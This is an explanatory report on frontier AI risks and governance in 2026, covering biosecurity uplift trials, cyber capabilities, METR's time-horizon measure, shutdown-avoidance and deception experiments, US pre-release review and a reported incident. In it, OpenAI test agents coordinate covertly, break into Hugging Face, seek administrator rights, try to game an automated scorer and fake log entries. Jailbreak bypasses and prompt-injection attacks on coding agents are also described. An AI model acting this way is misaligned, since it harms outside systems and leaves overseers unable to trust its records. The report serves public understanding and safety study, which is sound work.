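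Before the trial, biology experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the result and one another's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in novices' skill, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

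### Larger effects on screen, and the missing trials of experts

AI gives novices far more help with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They still did worse than the models alone, so some of the models' ability was lost when a beginner had to ask the questions and judge the answers. Both groups were small, and answering questions about a virus correctly doesn't show that someone could make one.

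Trained biologists may be the more urgent concern, because they already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview in a planning exercise with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a difference too large to put down to chance. Assessors thought none of the plans were fully workable. There seem to be no laboratory trials of this kind with experts. They would be harder to run, because few experts can spare eight weeks and success is difficult to define in research that nobody has done before.

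Newer models may give more help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, calls the laboratory evidence mixed but cites tests in which newer models could accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

### Why developers did not wait for the trial

The developers who added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution had little choice at the time, though the trial's modest result might make that look like an overreaction.

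One of the trial's authors explains the problem in a post for METR (2026). Developers used to rely on written tests as evidence of safety, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to be much help with a weapon. By early 2025 the leading models were beating experts on most of these tests. A high score did not prove that a model was dangerous, but it removed the main evidence that it was safe. Only a laboratory trial could replace that evidence, but a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. This trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and it cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still at work.

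The proposal is therefore to run such trials about twice a year, separately from any one release, and to use them to check what the quicker tests mean. If a later trial finds a problem, a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one whose weights it has published, so the proposal offers much less protection for open models. Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that starts only when a trial finds danger will be late. The trial is good evidence that the danger from novices with mid-2025 models was lower than most experts had thought, but it does not make the earlier precautions unreasonable.

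### Cyberattacks: from exercises to real flaws

Government testers had more evidence about cybersecurity, because they can have a model attack a real program without endangering anyone. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models could complete about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which normally requires a person with ten years of experience.

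CAISI's new duties include comparing Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading. These figures measure how easily someone can misuse or hijack a model, not how capable it is of carrying out attacks. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so a determined user could remove the safeguards.

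The strongest evidence came in April 2026 from Claude Mythos Preview, the model that soon pushed Washington towards reviewing models before release. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access to technology companies, financial institutions and other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, in the first weeks the model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, video-processing software used worldwide, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. It used Linux flaws that were already public to build working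 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

Mozilla's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in the Firefox browser in 2025. In April 2026, with the help of advanced models, they fixed 423. Some of the increase probably reflects extra effort by staff, since a company that receives hundreds of bug reports will assign more people to them.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in a striking result. But software flaws are easier to check than most claims about AI, because a program's maintainers can reproduce them and have to fix them. UK AISI also tested the model independently in April and found it to be the first that could take over the institute's small practice network. That network was weakly defended, so the result did not show that the model could do the same to a bank with a competent security team.

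On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best models of 2026 succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the previous generation and 23% for the best models a year earlier. Reproducing a flaw that has already been described is easier than finding a new one, but Mythos had done both by then.

This evidence does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Mozilla is an example of defenders winning, but it has the staff to write 423 fixes in a month. A hospital running old software might not install those fixes for a year. Attackers can also target the agents that defenders use. In tests cited by the UN panel, attackers who hid instructions in documentation or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

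### METR's time horizon

A measure that combines many tasks can show how fast AI agents are improving in general. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR first times people with the relevant skills on a range of tasks, mostly in software, that take anything from seconds to many hours. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and records how often the agent succeeds. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results:

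P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If a model had a horizon of four hours and b were 1, it would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The example also shows that people quote such different figures for similar models because they require different success rates. A company that needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time would have to limit this one to tasks of up to an hour. Bengio and colleagues used a stricter standard than METR's headline measure when they wrote in February 2026 that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

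The UN panel reproduced data in which the horizon doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 (about 3.5-fold growth a year) and every 4.6 months after that (about sixfold). In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, publicly available models had reached up to 27 hours, which implies an average doubling time of a little over four months.

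The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, so the two figures in that comparison were not measured in quite the same way. As the title of METR's update suggests, longer tasks are also harder to build and time, because someone has to pay skilled people to work on each one for days. A computer can check the answers to these tasks, which is not true of much valuable work, but METR reported that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

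The measure is useful to policymakers mainly as a warning about supervision. An agent that can do only a few minutes' work needs constant checking, but one that can do several days' work can make many mistakes, or do a lot of damage, before anyone checks on it. The time horizon does not measure whether an agent would try to do damage.

### Deception and test recognition

Researchers study that tendency by setting up artificial conflicts. They give a system a task and information that it is about to be shut down or replaced, then check whether it follows its safety instructions. The UN panel reports that systems in such experiments have broken their instructions to avoid being shut down. Some have also given false accounts of what they were doing, or identified the situation as a test.

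These experiments show that current systems can behave deceptively without being trained specifically to do so. Researchers design the situations, often so that breaking an instruction is the easiest way to finish the task, so the rate of deception in an experiment is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. It is also unclear why systems behave this way. A system may have acquired a lasting goal that conflicts with its instructions, given more weight to one instruction than to another, or reproduced a familiar story about a machine that resists its makers. If a lasting goal is the cause, the behaviour should recur in many settings and get worse as systems become more capable, whereas clearer instructions might fix most of it if the system is confused about which instruction to follow.

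Two methods may help to distinguish these cases. Researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which is useful only as long as that reasoning reflects how the model reached the answer. They can also train a second program to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, outsiders need much deeper access than developers usually grant.

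In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Five months later the UN panel wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". It did not repeat the judgement that current systems lacked the necessary abilities. The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Bengio and colleagues counted only cases with no clear way to regain control, while the UN panel wrote more loosely of losing control of "one or more AI agents".

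The lack of a guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions also does not show how likely a catastrophic failure is. Nobody can guarantee that an employee will follow instructions either, and companies manage that danger by limiting what any one employee can do. The finding matters because companies are giving AI agents wider powers while the methods for checking on them are still poor. It is a reason for ministers not to rely on an agent's obedience where a failure would be catastrophic.

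### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises these studies for ministers, who cannot read them all. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 mandated the report. More than 100 experts contribute, and a core team of about 30, chaired by Bengio, writes the text. The advisory panel includes nominees of China, India, the European Union and the United Nations. Bengio and colleagues also take comments from senior academics, companies and campaign groups.

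The nominees give technical feedback, but the writers have full discretion over the content and Bengio is ultimately responsible for it. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the text doesn't need line-by-line approval from governments. This lets the writers work faster and makes it harder for a country to remove a finding it dislikes. The British government helps pay for the work, since UK AISI staff provide much of the secretariat.

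The UK government published the first of three main editions, the interim *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, in May 2024. Full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No clear evidence that models helped more than the internet did | In some tests, newer models wrote better plans than experts with PhDs | Several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out help to novices |
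| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated tasks | AI could do tasks of low and medium complexity | Criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in real operations |
| Loss of control | Experts disagreed about how plausible it was | Current systems lacked the ability; experts differed widely about the next several years | Current systems still lacked the ability, but more often distinguished tests from real use |

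The judgements in every row became more serious, mainly because models could do more and people had begun to misuse them. The judgements did not include a probability of catastrophe, so they show a change in the evidence about abilities and leave readers to work out what it means for the overall danger. The 2026 edition also covers only risks that arise from the most advanced abilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered.

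The 2026 edition used evidence from before December 2025, so it does not cover the laboratory trial or Mythos. The trial would have made the biological section slightly more reassuring, and Mythos would have made the cyber section considerably more worrying.

Bengio and colleagues present disagreement mostly as uncertainty about particular questions. They do not know whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI, or how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds back people who want biological weapons. They present four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, and think progress could plausibly slow, continue or speed up dramatically. They acknowledge that contributors differ on some points, but do not say how many of the experts held each view.

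### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The British delegate, who supported it, asked the members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish them.

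Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. Its members wrote their first report in about six weeks, using figures up to May 2026, to have it ready for the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

They describe the result as a "broad consensus". At the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, Ressa called the contents "the minimum we all agree on" and the floor of the panel's concern. This overstates the agreement somewhat, because members did not have to endorse every point. It is plausible that the contents are a floor, since contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation to be included. But the panel does not say which members objected to what. It gives a very wide range of economic forecasts but says little about where members differed on control, which is the kind of information the British delegate had asked them to plan for.

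The two reports also overlap too much to count as separate confirmations of the same findings. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, at least two other UN panel members (Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir) advised the safety report, and the UN panel cites that report repeatedly. The UN panel mainly adds wider political standing, because its members come from 37 countries and it has a General Assembly vote behind it.

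The UN panel acknowledged that it could not say how far AI increases the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic, or under what conditions it would. In the same passage, it wrote that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making biological agents. This claim is well supported for planning and computer work, but the largest laboratory trial does not support it with any confidence for hands-on laboratory work. The panel also found little evidence about whether existing governance measures work.

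Another gap is that the panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, which the panel interprets as including military biological and chemical programmes. The most widely backed scientific body on AI therefore cannot assess what armed forces might do with the abilities it describes, although states are among the actors best able to use them. The members plan shorter papers on particular subjects between annual reports, and one appeared in September.

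### Does the panel leave out the people who build AI?

In a Tech Policy Press article, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's description of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". He compares this with earlier official definitions. The 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, included "human-defined objectives" and systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored the idea of design in its AI Act. The UN panel mentions neither objectives nor design. Salvaggio worries that laws based on such a definition would treat harm as something AI does and overlook the companies that decided how to build and sell it. He also argues that warnings about human extinction give these companies free advertising by making their products sound immensely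 powerful.

He is right about the definition, and the panel has the same habit elsewhere. When it writes that a model could "autonomously choose" to do badly on a test, a reader may forget that a company trained the model and that researchers designed the test. An official who has to assign legal responsibility needs to know both. His criticism is less fair to the rest of the text. The panel reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". Salvaggio also quotes a passage in which the panel blames design and deployment decisions for harm. The argument about advertising concerns who benefits from a warning, but a company can benefit from a true warning. The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were real, whether or not they helped Anthropic's reputation.

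At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and later added that doing so would politicise its work and damage its ability to present the evidence. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who was not bound by that restriction, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

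## April to July 2026: the United States moves towards review before release

In about three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the Trump administration barred one company from giving foreigners its best models and persuaded another to delay a public launch. It had done both by the time Guterres told governments in Geneva not to wait. The administration acted without a new law and denied that it was overseeing AI models.

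### First reactions to Mythos

Financial officials were the first to respond. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five major banks, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. They wanted to make sure the banks knew what Mythos and similar models might do and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, so the speed of the gathering is weaker evidence of alarm than it first appears. Still, Bessent and Powell considered an unreleased model important enough to raise with the bank heads directly.

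Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said Bessent had gone through the cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the briefing reflected those talks. If so, officials probably relied at first on Anthropic's own account of the model. They got an independent account later in April, when UK AISI tested it.

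The Commerce Department also widened its testing that spring. Leading American developers agreed to let CAISI and other agencies examine models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers before release, but the administration did not disclose the terms. Meanwhile, the White House was considering an order that would require approval before anyone could deploy a model.

Allied governments had to ask for access to Mythos. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic to use the model, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The Commission could not have demanded access, because its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models did not begin until August.

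### The order of 2 June

In May the White House briefed AI developers, cloud providers, chip companies and banks on a draft executive order. Under the draft, developers would have shared new models with the government up to 90 days before release, The Information reported. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers had reason to care about the length of the review, because at the pace METR has measured, with time horizons doubling about every four months, the frontier would advance by three-quarters of a doubling in 90 days.

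Trump postponed the signing in late May because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The White House had already invited leading AI executives (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text with the period cut to 30 days. The law firm A&O Shearman saw this as a compromise between officials who put national security first and those who opposed regulation.

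The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process. The agencies would build a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score above which a model became a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, would decide which models qualified.

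A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, who would use the model to find and repair flaws in important systems before attackers could exploit them. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, not when the public does, as much of the press reported. If the government had the model for the full 30 days and the partners then spent three weeks working on their own systems, the public would get the model 51 days after the government did.

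Developers did not have to take part, and Trump set no penalty for those that declined. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump also gave nobody a new power to stop a release if the test went badly. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of models and called such oversight "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation.

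The order differed from the duty Trump had revoked on his first day in office, which PPC Land thought it closely mirrored. Trump's order asked developers to provide their models voluntarily, whereas Biden's had required them to report the results of their own tests but had not asked for the models. Trump's order also defined danger more narrowly. Biden's had covered biological weapons and the evasion of human control as well as hacking, but under the new order, a model that could talk a novice through growing a virus would not be covered unless it was also good at cyberattacks. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements.

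The choice of the NSA also mattered because it left CAISI's parent department with only a consulting role, a role that BGR notes was missing from the May draft. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Gizmodo, that officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. People outside government were therefore likely to learn less from federal testing than before, though officials might learn more.

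Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA is therefore in a part of government that wants to use these models as well as judge them. The Congressional Research Service also warned in July that a thirty-day review might be too short to find some dangers, that a major developer might decline to take part, and that the sensitive details gathered in federal systems could attract spies. The time limit is less of a problem for cyber tests, which UK AISI can run quickly, than it would be for a laboratory trial that takes a year to organise.

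Outside commentators disagreed about whether the order went far enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark, and regretted that Trump had ruled out such a system. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations called the order a good start but wanted stronger policy.

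### Anthropic withdraws two models

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for general use built on the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep ordinary users from using Mythos's hacking abilities. On 12 June Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to comply.

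The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic privately that they had learned of a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. On 1 July Anthropic said the technique came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the evidence behind the decision therefore comes from the company it affected.

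Anthropic believed that the technique unlocked the hacking abilities in only one specific instance, and that it would get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that was right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. That warning is plausible, because researchers have found ways round the safeguards of many models, although the company had an obvious interest in making the flaw sound small. Officials also had reasonable grounds for caution, since the model had been public for three days and researchers who have found one bypass may well find more. Mythos was also more capable than the models Anthropic compared it with, so a bypass could have been more useful to an attacker.

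The legal tool is harder to defend. The directive rested on the rule that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. But a bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, and the directive by itself left Americans free to use both models. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called the export regulations a "strained fit". The Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology, and dangerous answers that a model has not yet written are at most potentially accessible. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

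Some observers suspected that the decision came from a grudge against Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it tried to prevent their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it doubtful that the model had seriously frightened officials, and described the decision as another attempt to hurt a company they disliked. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security, and pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Others thought Anthropic had brought the decision on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely.

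Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a process that was set out in law and "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter of 30 June. He cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that goods reach someone who is not supposed to have them. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Other developers cannot tell from Lutnick's phrase how strong their own safeguards would have to be. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. Anthropic said that Mythos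 5 was cleared for release to American organisations. This restriction is puzzling, because the letter had removed the need for any export licence.

### GPT-5.6 starts with a short guest list

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that it would release the model first to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said it had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities beforehand and was limiting the launch at their request. It also said it did not want this kind of government control over access to become the long-term norm (RANE, 2026). On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

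Much less is public about this decision than about Anthropic's. OpenAI said it acted because the government had asked. It did not describe a flaw like the one in Fable 5, and it cited no legal order. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework, so officials were reviewing the model before the rules for doing so were in place.

The episode weakens the theory that the June directive was only revenge against Anthropic, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and had signed a contract to supply the Defense Department's classified systems. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the restriction on a second company answered the question of whether Anthropic had received special treatment. The question is not quite settled, though, because officials asked OpenAI to limit a launch but ordered Anthropic to cut off existing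 customers.

### The framework stays secret

Officials finished the framework on time and presented it on 4 August to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to its terms and that the White House did not plan to publish it. A few details leaked. The government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that models with openly published weights were exempt for the time being, though officials were considering including them.

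There is a good argument for keeping the test secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to avoid the threshold, and a hostile state could learn what American officials fear most. This argument does not extend to the rest of the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that Trump's order designates the test as classified, but not the rest. A company could know how long a review lasts and how to contest the result without learning anything about hacking. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the tests secret but publishing a measure, based on computing power or ability, that would tell developers whether to expect a review. Secrecy may also defeat the purpose of a voluntary scheme. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the discussions would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

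Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued for the documents on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. Later that month the two sides reached an agreement on the request, but the government then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

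The government did have to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself. Another is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government cited as its only record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The government said it withheld these messages because the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

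The earliest of these messages is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced its limited launch. Officials were therefore telling companies which customers could have a new model more than a month before they finished the framework.

The government justified the secrecy mainly by saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also claimed protection for commercial secrets and for legal advice to the president.

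### Is this licensing?

A licensing system normally includes published criteria, a legal duty to get permission and a penalty for going ahead without it. The United States had none of these for AI models in the summer of 2026. The administration could cite Trump's explicit disclaimer, the word "voluntary" and the companies' agreement in August as evidence that it had not created such a system. Just Security, a legal forum, argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a licence without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop him if he tried.

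In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress examined what had happened rather than what the order permitted. Officials used export controls to take one developer's models off the market. Two weeks later a second developer accepted a request to limit its launch, and released the model widely only after officials approved. Conner argued that these steps together created a licensing system, though none did so alone, because every developer now knew what might follow a refusal. He worried that a president could reward friends and punish critics. For instance, the White House might secretly approve early access for one party's national committee but not the other's.

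Conner works for a liberal think tank, but people with very different politics reached a similar conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said its writer had been right to predict an involuntary system when Trump signed the order. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The James Madison Institute, a conservative group in Florida, feared that the White House could demand concessions on speech if it controlled a company's access to the market.

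The withheld messages give Conner's reading considerable support. Officials were clearing individual customers as well as studying models and passing on advice. The legal objection from Just Security helps a company only if it is willing to go to court. A developer that sues may win, but only after months in which its model becomes outdated and its competitors release theirs. Anthropic instead worked with officials and had its models back in under three weeks.

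"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes how Washington treated the most capable closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. It is less accurate for the industry as a whole, because Commerce left Anthropic's weaker models alone and the framework did not cover open-weight models. A developer could also still refuse, and no court had ruled on what the government could do in response. For someone worried about mass harm, the system had most of the disadvantages of a licence without its main benefit, the assurance that every dangerous model would be reviewed.

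Conner still accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. That is close to Anthropic's position. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) agreed that the secrecy was contrary to the rule of law, but one of its main fears was that testing would become as prescriptive as a licence. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which Lawfare published in October, still listed basic facts as unknown, including which models the framework covered.

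### Illinois and Geneva

States continued to make public rules while the federal government worked in private. In July Illinois enacted SB 315, which resembles the Californian and New York laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. California's SB 1047 would have required such audits two years earlier, from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The federal task force that Trump ordered in December 2025 could challenge the Illinois law in court.

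Governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after receiving the UN panel's preliminary report. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue for discussion and sharing experience. It could not require developers to submit models for testing or governments to share their results. The United States, which had voted against the panel in February, cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on 8 July.

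For other countries, access to the most capable models depended more on decisions by American officials and companies than on Geneva. The June directive had applied to allies and rivals alike. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply. After the June directive, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, had warned that decisions about who may use these models were increasingly being made outside open politics. No published rule set out whether a British bank could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own software.

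## July to December 2026: AI agents break into real systems, and newer tests

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had told them to. Until then, most of the evidence that AI systems would disobey instructions came from experiments that researchers had designed to provoke disobedience. By the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged that their models had entered real systems without permission during tests, and British government testers had reported a case of their own.

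### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay METR, but gave it free access to its models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

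OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret string of characters called a flag. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each one to work alone. But the agents shared some internal software, and by 8 July some were using it to leave one another messages. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through one improvised message board.

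On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details left exposed on the internet. The next day agents accessed files on one of the company's servers and then ran their own code there. By early on 12 July they had reached private databases and code. About 700 agents took part. A large share of them then stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face blocked the rest on 13 July.

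About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model OpenAI had not intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. METR studied only agents that had found the message board, a small fraction of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack once it began, but that figure does not show what a typical agent would have done.

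### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than trying to steal the answers.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as instructed. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They held back from using these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

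The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. At least 20% of those METR studied expressed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. All the faked entries METR found were small trials. In the cases it saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people. That is less alarming than a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff, but faked entries could still mislead an investigator who relies on the same records.

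METR is less certain about the motive than about the events. The transcripts were too long for its three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text notes. METR also admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

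The agreed scope left out how training had produced this behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI had responded, and what happened next. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on some of OpenAI's own computers, according to a talk the company gave at the Black Hat security conference.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue, but now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It also used the word misalignment for an earlier case in which its agents took over a German wiki forum. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, accused the company of keeping that case quiet.

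### Anthropic, Meta and Google report their own cases

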